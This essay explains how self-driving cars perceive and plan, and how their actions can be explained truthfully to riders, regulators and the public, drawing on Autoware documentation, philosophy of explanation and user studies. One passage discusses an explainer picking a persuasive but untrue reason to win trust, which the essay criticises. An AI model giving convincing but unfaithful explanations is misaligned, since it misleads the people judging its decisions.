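# Explaining what a self-driving car sees and does to people who are not experts

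## What a self-driving car perceives and who asks about it

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake in place of a human driver. Its passengers, called riders, are not expected to drive. Such cars already run as an ordinary taxi service. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US cities.

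A passenger in a robotaxi has no driver to ask why the car braked hard. The car's software holds much of the information needed to answer, but as lists of objects, positions, probabilities and candidate paths that few people outside the company could read. Explaining a self-driving car means turning those lists into words that riders, regulators and the public can understand and that accurately describe what the software did.

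### From the sensors to the brakes

Engineers have traditionally divided driving into stages, each using the output of the one before. Autoware, an open-source driving system, is a good example because its public documentation lists each field of the data passed between stages. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* has seven parts: sensing, map, localization (working out where the car itself is), perception, planning, control and the interface to the vehicle. Most of what a person might want explained happens in perception, planning and control.

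Cameras give images, lidar bounces laser light off surfaces to give a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar gives distances and speeds. These raw sensor measurements do not yet identify objects such as pedestrians or vans.

The perception system is the software that turns sensor data into objects with classes, positions and speeds. In Autoware's *Perception component design* this takes three steps. Detection finds the objects in the current frame, tracking gives each one an identity number and estimates its speed, and prediction works out the paths it might take next, with a probability for each. The resulting record, as Autoware's *Perception* defines it, holds for every object:

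- a probability that the object exists at all
- class labels, with a probability for each
- position, speed and acceleration, with their uncertainty
- shape
- predicted paths, with a confidence for each

ROS's *ObjectClassification*, the message format for this part of the record, has only twelve labels: car, truck, bus, trailer, motorcycle, bicycle, pedestrian, animal, hazard, something the car can safely drive over (a leaf), something it can safely drive under (an overpass), and unknown. It has no label for a child, a police officer or a person in a wheelchair, so an explanation that mentions a child has to get that word from another source.

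Two other outputs matter for explanation. The perception system reports the colour of each traffic light, any arrow, and a confidence score. It also divides the ground around the car into a grid and estimates the probability that each cell is occupied. Cells that the sensors cannot see count as unknown, and a person or vehicle may suddenly emerge from these blind spots.

The planner chooses where the car will go in increasingly precise steps. In Autoware's *Planning*, it starts with a route, which is a sequence of lanes from start to destination. It then produces a path, which gives approximate positions, a maximum speed and the area the car may drive in, and finally a trajectory, which is a sequence of precise positions, speeds and accelerations. Some planners generate several candidate trajectories and score them. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*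 (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes one that ran on a real test car. Its developers trained it on 80 hours of expert human driving, and it picks the candidate that most closely resembles what a human would do. Telling a rider that the car stopped because the stopping trajectory had the highest score would be accurate but wouldn't help them.

Control is the last stage. The command in Autoware's *Control* consists of a steering angle, a speed, an acceleration and a few related quantities. A command to brake includes no information about the pedestrian who made braking necessary, so the reason for an action has to come from an earlier stage.

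The planner does not always make the decision to stop, though. Autoware's automatic emergency braking reads the object list and the lidar points directly, so it can stop the car for something the planner missed. Kenny and colleagues found a similar case on a closed course. Their car reliably stopped for a cyclist, which looked like competent driving. They later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had not accounted for the cyclist and had chosen trajectories that would have ended in a collision. A separate set of built-in rules had overruled the planner and stopped the car, so an explanation based only on the planner's data would have been wrong.

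### An invented scene

The following scene and all its numbers are invented. A self-driving car is travelling along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 8 m/s (about 29 km/h) |
| Distance to the pedestrian | 18 m ahead |
| Class scores for the pedestrian | pedestrian 0.72, cyclist 0.25, other 0.03 |
| Traffic light | 60 m ahead, green |
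| Following cyclist | 12 m behind |

At a steady 8 m/s, the car would reach the pedestrian in 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 seconds. Suppose the planner stops the car 3 m short, which leaves 15 m for braking. To brake evenly from speed *v* to a halt over distance *d*, a car needs a deceleration of *v*² ÷ 2*d*. Here that is 64 ÷ 30, or about 2.1 m/s², well within what ordinary brakes can do on a dry road. The stop takes 3.75 seconds.

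How hard the car must brake depends heavily on when it starts braking. If it starts half a second late, it covers another 4 m first and then needs to brake at about 2.9 m/s². If it starts a full second late, it needs about 4.6 m/s².

Only some of the other entries bear on the decision. The green light is 7.5 seconds away, so it gives the car no reason to slow. The cyclist behind is travelling at the same speed as the car and is only 1.5 seconds back, which is a reason not to brake harder than necessary. The 0.25 score for "cyclist" reflects the perception system's remaining uncertainty about who or what came out from behind the van, and is unrelated to the cyclist behind the car. Until the pedestrian appeared, the ground behind the van was one of the unknown cells in the grid.

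Uncertainty in the class scores affects how the car should describe an object more than how it should brake. The car should stop for either a pedestrian or a cyclist 18 m ahead in its path, although a cyclist would probably clear the path sooner. But somebody has to decide whether the system should report "pedestrian" to the rider when that class scores 72%.

### When one network does several jobs

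So far the stages have been separate programs with readable data between them. Newer systems merge them. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the change in steps. First, a learned planner replaces the hand-written one but still reads a list of objects. Then developers train perception and planning together, while keeping an interface between them that engineers can inspect. Later, one neural network takes in sensor data and produces a trajectory, with no separate detection of traffic lights or lanes. In the invented scene, such a network might brake correctly, but it would produce no "pedestrian 0.72" entry for anyone to look up. Autoware's engineers consider this a serious drawback because it makes the network hard to debug and validate. Their plan ends with a hybrid, in which separate perception modules and a "safety guardian" check the network's output.

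Merged systems are usually called "end-to-end", which is misleading because many still have distinct internal structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the influential designs keep a good deal of it, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. They are called end-to-end because their developers train all the parts together towards the final driving. Waymo's cars are an example. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a model that is trained end-to-end but still produces representations of objects, their attributes and the elements of the road. It also describes a separate onboard layer that checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

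This kind of structure helps anyone who has to explain the car, though less so when the system learns its own way of representing objects. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* contrasts two ways of representing an object. In early systems, a programmer chose the fields: type of vehicle, speed, whether the turn signal is on. A newer technique, which the article's author suspects Waymo uses, represents each object as a vector, a long row of numbers whose meaning the network learns in training. In the article, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov defends the learned approach by arguing that nobody can list in advance all the variables a good driver needs. He may well be right, but this approach weakens the link between the label people see and the car's decision. The label "pedestrian, 18 m" is part of what the planner acted on if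 the planner uses only the object list. But if it uses learned vectors, the same label can describe the street correctly and still omit whatever in the vector tipped the decision.

Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, present their systems as single networks. Understanding AI questions whether this is entirely true, citing a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram. Some of the newest networks produce sentences about their driving along with the trajectory. An explainer can use these sentences, but they may not be the right ones.

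### Describing the scene and explaining the action

Scene descriptions are easy to confuse with explanations. A scene description states what is around the car and what the car is doing, while an explanation gives a reason for something the car did, is doing or is about to do. This definition of an explanation follows Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), who require in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that an explanation offer "a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome in a form its audience can understand. They similarly classify "What are you doing?" as a non-causal question, and "Why did you do X?", "Why did you not do Y?" and "What would you do if Z?" as causal questions.

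In the invented scene, "a pedestrian has stepped out and the car is braking" is a scene description, while "the car is braking because a pedestrian has stepped out" is an explanation. Both include the same two events, but only the explanation gives a cause, so it would be false if the car were braking for the van, even though the description would still be true. Riders may hear the description as an explanation anyway, since people tend to assume that two things mentioned together are connected.

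Kenny and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with a real car. It kept stopping just short of a pick-up and drop-off zone, and the safety driver (the trained person at the wheel of a test vehicle, who can take over) thought the zone was the cause. The researchers' read-out of the planner pointed instead to parked cars nearby. When the driver moved the car further from them, it set off again. An accurate description of the scene could have included both the zone and the parked cars, but only the parked cars belonged in an explanation of why the car had stopped.

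Some software records the reasons for a car's actions as well as the objects it detects. Autoware's planning modules publish "planning factors", short codes for why the car is stopping or slowing. These include codes for obstacles on a crosswalk, along the route ahead, and in other lanes at an intersection. Autoware's *Planning factors* suggests showing them to operators and passengers. Each code comes with a stopping position, the distance to it, and a status that changes from "approaching" to "stopped". For the invented scene, which has no crosswalk, the entry would be roughly "route obstacle, 15 m, approaching". This reason comes from the part of the software that made the decision, but it does not identify the obstacle as a pedestrian. Somebody would have to get that information from the perception system's record and match it to the right object.

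The codes also have gaps, even for following the car in front, which is about the most common thing a car does in traffic. The current version of Autoware's *Planning factors* notes that the module that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead reports its behaviour as "unknown", though an earlier module sent a specific code for this for a few months up to January 2025.

### Three audiences and their decisions

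Omeiza and colleagues divide the people who need explanations into end-users, developers and technicians, and regulators and insurers. Developers can read the data themselves. Among everyone else, three audiences make different decisions, and each needs a different explanation of the same event.

Riders decide whether to get in, stay in, or ask the car to stop. Unlike the safety drivers in many experiments, they cannot take the wheel. In the invented scene, a rider feels the car brake for nearly four seconds, and the van may hide the cause. Omeiza and colleagues expect riders to be confused when a car changes its trajectory without explanation. The rider mainly needs to know whether the stop was normal and whether the car is still safe to sit in.

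Regulators decide whether to permit a service and whether to investigate it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November 2026. Paoletto reports that three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and that the department cited "recurring incursions" into such zones despite earlier corrective action. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo also restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it reviewed its performance. The California ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026). In the same month, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

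Decisions like these require knowing why a car entered a closed lane, not just that it did. The perception system might have missed the cones, the map might have shown the lane as open, or the planner might have had every cone in its data and still chosen a path between them. Each fault needs a different repair, so a regulator who cannot tell them apart has little basis for judging whether the company has fixed the problem.

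Accident investigators may have only the car's own records to work from. Omeiza and colleagues, who group investigators with regulators, cite the Molly problem, a thought experiment from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when an empty self-driving car hits her, and there are no witnesses. Any account of what happened has to start from what the car detected and which road rules and signs it acted on.

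The public, most of whom have not chosen to ride in a self-driving car, decides what to accept on its streets. This group includes the pedestrian and the following cyclist in the invented scene, as well as their neighbours, who may never meet the car but can complain to a city council or vote for someone who promises to keep such cars out. When an incident happens, they rarely get an explanation from the company, though they may get a video. One widely shared clip from Highway 280 in San Francisco shows a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing the traffic. Viewers can see what happened but have to guess whether the car failed to detect the officers, or detected them and did not treat them as a reason to hold back.

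## Deciding what a good explanation must do

Anyone who wants to explain a self-driving car needs a standard for good explanations before building anything. Without one, they will usually choose the explanation that sounds best. Philosophers and psychologists worked out much of this standard before robotaxis existed. They argued that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and that they expect a few causes chosen to suit them rather than a full list.

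### Why this and not that

In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis (1986) held that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. His example is a car crash. An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car all helped to cause it, and each has causes of its own, going back to before the driver's grandmother was born. If one person blames the tyre and another blames the driver's upbringing, Lewis thinks they don't contradict each other, because they have picked out different parts of the same history.

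The car's stop in the invented scene also has many causes, including the pedestrian's step into the road, the van's position, the car's speed and the way engineers built the planner. To choose among them, an explainer has to know what the listener expected to happen instead. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends and plenty of trains also helped cause the visit, but it doesn't explain the choice, because it would have been just as much a cause of going to Oxford.

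Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, found a gap in Lewis's account. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis as well. The Monash invitation would then not explain his choice of Monash over Oxford, yet it would still meet Lewis's condition, since it could never have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton instead looks for a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. He admits that this works smoothly only when there are two real cases to compare. A rider compares the stop with a drive that never took place, which is closer to another of Lipton's examples, where a field deflects a particle from a straight line much as the pedestrian makes the car stop.

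The same stop therefore needs different explanations for different foils.

| What the listener expected instead | What could have made the difference |
|---|---|
| Carrying on at 8 m/s | The pedestrian in the car's path |
| Braking sooner | The van, which hid the pedestrian |
| Braking harder | 15 m was enough for a gentle stop, and a cyclist was close behind |
| Steering around the pedestrian | An oncoming car in the next lane, if there was one |

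"Because of the pedestrian" answers only the first of these questions. It doesn't explain why the car didn't steer around the pedestrian, because the pedestrian was a reason to steer too. Miller (2017) makes the same point in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* with the example of Elizabeth, who opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead.

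Foils also explain much of why different audiences want different explanations. In an example Lipton takes from earlier writers, a peasant in India blames a famine on drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government's failure to store food. The peasant is comparing this year with other years, and the official is comparing India with other countries. Similarly, a passenger in one of the Waymo cars that entered the Highway 101 construction closure would want to know why it drove in instead of stopping. A regulator may be more interested in why the software still made this mistake after the company took corrective action.

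Some philosophers doubt that every why-question has a foil. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, report that David-Hillel Ruben is one of them, and that he thinks older theories could handle the contrast anyway. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who argue that some questions ask only how a fact came about and call for an unbroken chain of causes. Both sides can be right when it comes to explaining cars. Riders mostly ask when something surprises them, so they have an alternative in mind, whereas an accident investigator may want the whole chain.

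In practice, people rarely state their foil. Miller suggests that software could infer it from what would have been normal in the situation. Researchers who build explanation tools often pick the foil themselves. *D'BEAST* (2026), a method for explaining driving agents from logs of their bad experiences, explains why an agent took action A rather than action B, where B is what a failing version of the agent would have done. This comparison suits a developer who wants to know what the agent learned from its mistakes, but a rider may have a different foil in mind.

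### A few causes, chosen for someone

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people almost never expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, with predictable biases, such as favouring whatever was abnormal. He also found that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes, so a rider would probably gain little from hearing that the perception system scored an object 0.72 for "pedestrian", even though the number is accurate.

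Miller distinguishes between finding causes and explaining them. An engineer who extracts the chain of causes from the software and displays it has only found the causes, and most people could not turn that display into an explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the factor with the most statistical weight in a decision is not always the one to mention, because relevance also depends on what the listener already believes and wants to know. For example, if the rider saw a pedestrian step out, it might be more useful to mention a cyclist behind.

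Choosing which causes to mention also gives the explainer some power. Miller observes that an explainer who wants to win trust might do better with a less likely but convincing explanation than with the true cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues treat this as a danger, since the explainer may want trust while the listener wants to understand, and a well-chosen reason can discourage people from challenging a bad decision. A robotaxi company, for example, has an interest in keeping its passengers calm. So we cannot judge an explanation by how convincing it is.

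### Four tests

Lewis lists seven ways in which an explanation can go wrong. It can be false, say too little, be true only by luck, repeat old news, cover a part of the history that the listener doesn't care about, be too hard to absorb, or leave an earlier mistake uncorrected. He thought these would apply just as well to information about Melbourne's trams. For a self-driving car, they reduce to four tests:

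- **Correct about the scene:** what the explanation states about the surroundings is true.
- **Faithful to the decision:** the reason it gives is what in fact produced the car's action.
- **Understood:** the listener can afterwards state or predict something about the car correctly.
- **Useful:** it helps with the decision that this listener has to make.

Lewis needed only one entry for falsehood, but an explanation of a car's behavior needs two tests, one for whether its facts are true and one for whether they are why the car acted. An explanation can state true facts about the street and still give a false reason. In Kenny and colleagues' trial, the safety driver said the car had stopped because of a drop-off zone, which was there but was not the reason.

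An explanation can also match what the planner acted on but be false about the street. This would happen if a plastic sheet blew out from behind the van, the perception system classified it as a pedestrian, and the explanation was "The car braked because a pedestrian stepped out." "The car braked because it mistook a plastic sheet for a pedestrian" would pass both tests, and an investigator would learn far more from it.

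An explanation can be correct and faithful but mean nothing to the listener, as when a rider hears that the stopping trajectory had the highest score. It can also be clear but useless. "The car stopped because something was in its way" is easy to follow, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a fault needs a recall. A rider may also do the right thing without understanding the explanation. "Obstacle response active, remain seated" could keep a rider safely seated even if they don't know what an obstacle response is.

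Lewis's point about luck matters most for software that writes explanations from video alone. Such a program might guess "pedestrian" and happen to name the planner's actual reason. One lucky guess is no evidence that the next explanation will be right, so engineers have to check faithfulness against the car's decisions over many cases, using methods that need access to the software. An engineer with the right records can run the first two tests without any listeners. The other two require listeners, and a rider and a regulator may give opposite results for the same sentence.

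### Five sentences about one stop

Suppose the van blocks the rider's view, and the car's records confirm that its planner stopped for the pedestrian. The table applies the tests to five things the car could tell the rider. The last two columns are only expectations, and a trial with real riders could prove them wrong.

| Sentence | Correct | Faithful | Understood | Useful to the rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
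| Description: "A pedestrian has stepped out and the car is braking." | Yes | States no reason | Probably | Partly |
| Cause: "The car is braking because a pedestrian stepped out." | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Purpose: "The car is braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian." | Yes | Depends on the planner | Probably | Yes |
| Counterfactual: "Had the pedestrian stayed on the kerb, the car would not have braked." | Yes | Needs a further check | With more effort | Partly |
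| Reassurance: "Everything is fine. The car is keeping you safe." | Too vague to check | States no reason | Nothing to learn | No |

The description is the safest sentence for the company because it gives no reason that could be wrong, even if riders infer one from it.

Saying that the car would not have braked if the pedestrian had stayed on the kerb claims more than saying that the pedestrian caused the braking. If a second pedestrian had been one step behind, the first would still have caused the braking, but the car would have braked for the second even if the first had stayed on the kerb. Miller's review includes an everyday example with the same structure, in which pressing a remote key would have unlocked the car if the speaker's wife had not already unlocked it. The counterfactual would also be false if the car would have slowed anyway because of the hidden ground behind the van.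 But it makes a definite prediction, which an engineer could test by deleting the pedestrian from the recorded data and running the planner again to see whether it still brakes.

The purpose sentence adds a claim about why the car braked. That claim is straightforward for a planner that compares candidate paths by their risk of collision, but less so for the planner that Kenny and colleagues studied, which imitates human drivers and may not explicitly calculate the risk of hitting anyone.

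On Lipton's account, the reassurance "to keep you safe" fails because it fits braking, carrying on and steering around the pedestrian equally well, so it cannot explain why the car did one rather than another. An anxious rider may like to hear it, but Lewis thought that this gives an explanation no merit at all, not even a little to weigh against its being false. Whether such reassurances raise trust anyway is a separate and more worrying question.

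### What people preferred in 14 driving scenes

Philosophy can rule out the reassurance as a good explanation, but it can't settle whether people prefer a cause, a purpose or a counterfactual. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for driving. It calls purpose-based explanations teleological and cause-based ones mechanistic.

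The researchers animated 14 short scenes, seen from above, each with one blue car to explain. In one, the car turns a corner and stops for pedestrians on a crossing that a building had hidden. In another, it brakes sharply as a ball rolls out from behind a truck, followed by a child. They recruited 54 people in the United States, showed each of them seven scenes, and told them where the blue car was going. Half read that the blue car was self-driving, and half read only that it was a car. For each scene, everyone wrote four answers: a description, a purpose, a cause and a counterfactual.

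A separate group of 382 people then rated the answers, except for the descriptions. Each person saw one scene and 13 explanations of it, and each of the 986 explanations received at least five ratings. The raters scored whether an explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These scores were so closely correlated that the researchers averaged them into a single measure of quality. The texts and ratings are public as the HEADD dataset (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions).

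Purpose-based answers scored slightly better than counterfactual ones (estimated effect β = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13), but causal answers did just as well (β = 0.10, 0.05 to 0.14). The quality of the writing seems to matter far more than the type of explanation. For the crossing scene, the published examples of purpose-based answers range from 2.06 to 4.8 on a five-point scale, and the causal ones from 2 to 4.78. The raters also judged whether each explanation helped them decide when to trust the car. On this measure, the advantage over counterfactual answers fell to 0.04 for both types, and the interval for purpose-based answers included zero.

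The better evidence for purpose is the raters' own judgement of how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, regardless of which question its writer was answering. This judgement was the best predictor of rated quality. Gyevnar and colleagues removed one predictor at a time from their statistical model and compared the fit using AIC, a score where lower is better. Removing perceived purpose gave a score of 14,262, compared with 14,139 for removing mentions of road layout and traffic laws and 14,108 for removing mentions of other road users. Perceived purpose improved ratings even for answers to the causal and counterfactual questions.

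People also mentioned purpose without being asked. When told only to describe what the car did, writers used phrases such as "to let" or "in order to" in 138 of 361 descriptions (38%). Most of the rated explanations (73%) mixed at least two types. "The car is braking because a pedestrian stepped out, to avoid hitting them" would be normal in this dataset, and the results don't require a designer to choose between the cause and the purpose.

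Whether the writer believed the blue car had a human driver made no measurable difference. Gyevnar and colleagues infer that people readily explain machines as they explain other people. This is plausible, but only the writers were split into two groups. The rating questions called the car self-driving, so the study does not show how raters would judge the same sentence about a human driver.

Raters preferred longer explanations and ones that named more causes, which seems to conflict with the advice to give only a few. But they were reading on a screen in a paid study, not sitting in traffic, and the worst-rated examples gave very little information, such as "It just followed the directions". The result is a good reason not to cut explanations down to a phrase, but it is weak evidence that riders want a paragraph while the car is braking.

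### Counterfactuals and contrasts

The result does not refute the idea that explanations compare what happened with what did not, because counterfactual and contrastive explanations are different. As Miller distinguishes them, a counterfactual explanation changes the cause, for example by imagining that the pedestrian stayed on the kerb, while a contrastive explanation compares outcomes, such as the car braking instead of carrying on.

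To get purposes, Gyevnar and colleagues asked why the car "took these actions over different actions", which is a contrastive question in Lipton's sense. To get counterfactuals, they asked people to describe changes to the scene that would make the car act differently. This is a different task from explaining what the car did, and some writers could not think of any change for the scenes with a sharp bend or a highway merge. The raters then judged all the answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did, which put the counterfactuals at a disadvantage.

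A contrast can even reveal the purpose of an action. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) explains why a vehicle drove down road A by working out what would have happened on another route. If the other route was slower, the vehicle took road A to save time. In the invented scene, the same method gives "if the car had not braked, it would have hit the pedestrian". Gyevnar and colleagues point out that such a counterfactual contains a purpose, because it changes the car's action and shows what the action prevented. Their counterfactual question was unlikely to produce many sentences of this kind.

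Counterfactual explanations have done better elsewhere. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) showed people the decisions of a fictional app that uses five facts, including a person's weight and how much they drank, to judge whether they are over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group read explanations like "Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more", and another read explanations like "Zoe was under the limit because she drank little". Two more groups saw the same cases relabelled as decisions by an unfamiliar app about chemical safety.

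In the first experiment, with 177 people, participants rated the counterfactuals clearly more helpful. But when they predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases, the counterfactuals gave them no advantage over the causal explanations. Accuracy averaged 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Gyevnar and colleagues cite this work as an example of counterfactuals improving prediction, but this experiment does not support that claim.

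The second experiment asked 173 other people to imagine that the data were their own and to decide whether they would drive, or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals did lead to more accurate decisions overall, though the effect was small. They helped when the app's verdict was good, while causal explanations helped more when it was bad. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation guides people better when it mentions the bad outcome, as a counterfactual does after a good verdict ("would have been over the limit") and a causal explanation does after a bad one.

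For a self-driving car, this would favour explanations that mention the collision, such as "to avoid hitting a pedestrian", over ones such as "had the pedestrian stayed on the kerb". But a drink-driving app is very different from a robotaxi, and nobody in either study was sitting in a moving car.

Drinkers can also change how much they drink, whereas a rider can't control where the pedestrian walks. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of smart homes and similar environments with only 17 participants, describes the same difference. Some of its counterfactuals proposed a specific change that would fix the problem. In scenes where the user could change nothing, the counterfactual and the causal explanation differed only in wording. So a counterfactual is likely to be most useful to people who control the condition it mentions. If it were true, "If the closure had been on the map, the car would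 have left the freeway" would give a regulator and a mapping team something to act on, but the passenger could do nothing about it.

### Whether a good rating means anything

Gyevnar and colleagues measured what people thought of explanations, which is close to measuring plausibility, or whether an explanation sounds right to a listener. They did not test what people learned from the explanations, since raters did not have to predict what the blue car would do next. They also did not test faithfulness, because the writers were explaining animations and had no planner's record to consult.

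The objection is serious because participants in Celar and Byrne's first experiment preferred one type of explanation but learned no more from it. Gyevnar and colleagues accept that people's ratings of an explanation may not match how much it helps them understand, and they leave open whether explaining the purpose of a car's actions helps people predict what it will do.

Explaining a car's goal might help people predict what it will do, because goals stay the same when circumstances change. Someone who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual road is closed, so a person who knows the goal can predict the detour. A rider who learns that the car brakes to avoid hitting people could expect it to brake for a child on a scooter. The explanation "because a pedestrian stepped out" covers that case less obviously. Comprehension tests would have to confirm this benefit. Until they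 do, ratings are a reasonable way to choose between two explanations that have passed the tests of correctness and faithfulness, but high ratings can't excuse an explanation that has failed either test.

### Whether a car can have a purpose

The other objection is that a neural network doesn't want anything. Saying that a car braked to avoid a pedestrian seems to credit it with a goal, and perhaps with concern for the pedestrian.

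One reply is that people talk about machines as if they had minds all the time and are rarely misled. Gyevnar and colleagues give the example of saying that a laptop won't talk to the printer. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which means predicting a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Dennett also distinguished two meanings of "why", one asking for a cause and the other for a purpose. Miller gives the example that planets are round because of physics and for no purpose, whereas ball bearings are round because their designers needed them to be. A car's brakes and planner were also designed for a purpose, so there is a true answer to what the braking is for even if the car has no mind.

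Lewis offers a stronger reply in his discussion of lungs. "We have lungs because they keep us alive" is a claim about causes. It means that whatever process produced lungs tends to produce organs that keep animals alive, but it doesn't specify the process. Similarly, "the car is braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian" means that the braking came from a process that tends to prevent collisions. That can be true of a planner that calculates collision risk, and also of one that learned to copy human drivers who brake for people. It would be false if the car had stopped because of a sensor fault and the pedestrian happened to be there.

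But the purpose sentence is uninformative about faults for the same reason that it is so widely true. When built-in rules stopped Kenny and colleagues' car for the cyclist, "it braked to avoid hitting the cyclist" would have been true of the car as a whole and would have hidden the planner's failure. This hardly matters to a rider, but a regulator or an engineer needs to know the cause, including which part of the software produced the action.

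Gyevnar and colleagues warn that explaining a car's actions by their purpose can also shift blame. After a crash, a company could describe the car as though it were a person who had made a choice, and so draw attention away from the people who designed it. Their example of risky wording is "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian". A designer can reduce the risk by stating the purpose of the action without a mental verb, as in "the car is braking to avoid a pedestrian", which doesn't suggest that the car has wishes. Describing the purpose is still a poor choice after a collision, because "the car was trying to avoid the pedestrian" would be compatible with every possible fault.

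## Turning a traffic scene into everyday words

A person can easily write "The car is braking because a pedestrian stepped out." Software has to produce that sentence from a list of objects and numbers. This requires deciding which objects to mention, what to call them, how to say where they are, whether to cite a road rule, and whether to express uncertainty. An engineer has to write a rule for each decision or train a program to make it.

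### Objects and the links between them

The perception system records the pedestrian's position as coordinates, but an everyday sentence describes it as a relation, such as being in the car's lane. Software often stores relations in a scene graph, which *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (2026) defines as a set of nodes for the objects in a scene and a set of links for the spatial relations between them. The format is the same whichever sensors detected the objects.

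Schmidt, Enzweiler and Valada (2025), in *GraphPilot*, built scene graphs for traffic. Their nodes include road users, traffic lights and signs, and parts of the road such as lanes and junctions. Their links record things like distance, direction, which lane an object is in, and which lane a traffic light controls. Software then writes out each link as a subject, a relation and an object. In this style, the invented scene would include:

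- pedestrian *is in* car's lane
- pedestrian *is in front of* car
- cyclist *is behind* car
- traffic light *controls traffic of* car's lane

Schmidt and colleagues wrote these statements as input for driving models, but they are almost plain enough to read aloud. They only describe the scene, because no link records that the pedestrian made the car brake. There are also too many of them, since the car, pedestrian, van, cyclist and traffic light already form 10 pairs, and a junction with 30 objects has 435.

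The words for how things relate to each other also need care. According to *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation* (2026), general-purpose scene graphs describe traffic badly because the models that generate them tend to produce simple, common relations such as "on". A pedestrian is "on the road" whether they are walking along its edge or stepping in front of the car. "Crossing" and "ahead in my lane" are more useful because they are relevant to what the car has to do.

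Distances also have to become words. *Explainable Scene Understanding with Qualitative Representations and Graph Neural Networks* (Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2025) uses four labels, from "very close" to "very far", separated by fixed thresholds. This is simple, but it ignores speed. A pedestrian 18 m away is close for a car travelling at 8 m/s but not especially close for one moving at walking pace.

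### Picking the object that matters

Most objects in a street don't affect what the car does. Belmecheri and colleagues trained a neural network to find the relevant ones, using 2,465 scene graphs built from real driving recordings in which people had marked the object that mattered. The network classified 87% of the objects correctly, but only 18% of the objects it picked as relevant were ones that people had marked, and it missed 37% of the marked objects.

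Accuracy is a poor measure here because nearly every object is irrelevant. Another version of the network reached 96% accuracy while finding only 7% of the marked objects. The low figures may slightly understate the network's performance, since the training data allowed only one relevant object per frame and a street can easily have two. But an explainer built on this network would still mention many irrelevant objects.

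Choosing which objects to mention is easier when the software starts from the action it has to explain. *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Qualitative Scene Understanding and Explanations* (2024) describes training a separate classifier for each action, such as stopping. The classifier scores each pair of objects by how likely their recent relations are to have caused that action, and the pairs that score above a threshold become the explanation. Lowering the threshold brings in more objects.

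### Engineers' names and riders' names

Engineers choose object classes that help the car drive. For example, two of the twelve ROS labels are for things the car can safely drive over or under, a distinction that matters to a planner but few people would make in conversation. In everyday speech, people often describe an object's role or what it is doing. One person describing a driving video wrote that a car changed lanes because "the school bus in front of it is stopping". An object list with only the label "bus" would omit both the role and the action, which are important to this explanation.

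Names for places have the same problem. Engineers call the car whose actions they are studying the "ego vehicle". In his doctoral thesis, *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2022), the Oxford researcher Daniel Omeiza divides the road into an ego lane, incoming lanes with traffic coming the other way, and outgoing lanes with traffic going the same way. These names are precise, but "a car in the outgoing lane" would puzzle most riders, who would probably say "the next lane". A later version of his explainer replaced "ego's lane" with "my lane", so a typical observation became "vehicle ahead on my lane".

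Designers also have to choose an explainer's specificity, or how finely it names things. That later version, which Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) built for an experiment with riders in a driving simulator, described in *A Transparency Paradox?*, has a specific setting and an abstract one. The abstract setting calls pedestrians "road users" and everything else that moves, including bicycles, "vehicles". It calls a traffic light a "traffic sign" and leaves out the colour. The researchers chose this vagueness to hide the perception system's mistakes, but it makes some explanations misleading, since a rider who hears about a traffic sign may well look for a sign.

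### Whether to cite a rule

Omeiza's thesis proposes a general template that explains the car's action by citing certain observations and a road rule. The 2024 explainer leaves out the rule, which often makes little difference because an observation such as "the traffic light is red" already implies it. A rule is more useful when nothing visible explains the car's behaviour, for example when it slows down outside a school with no children in sight.

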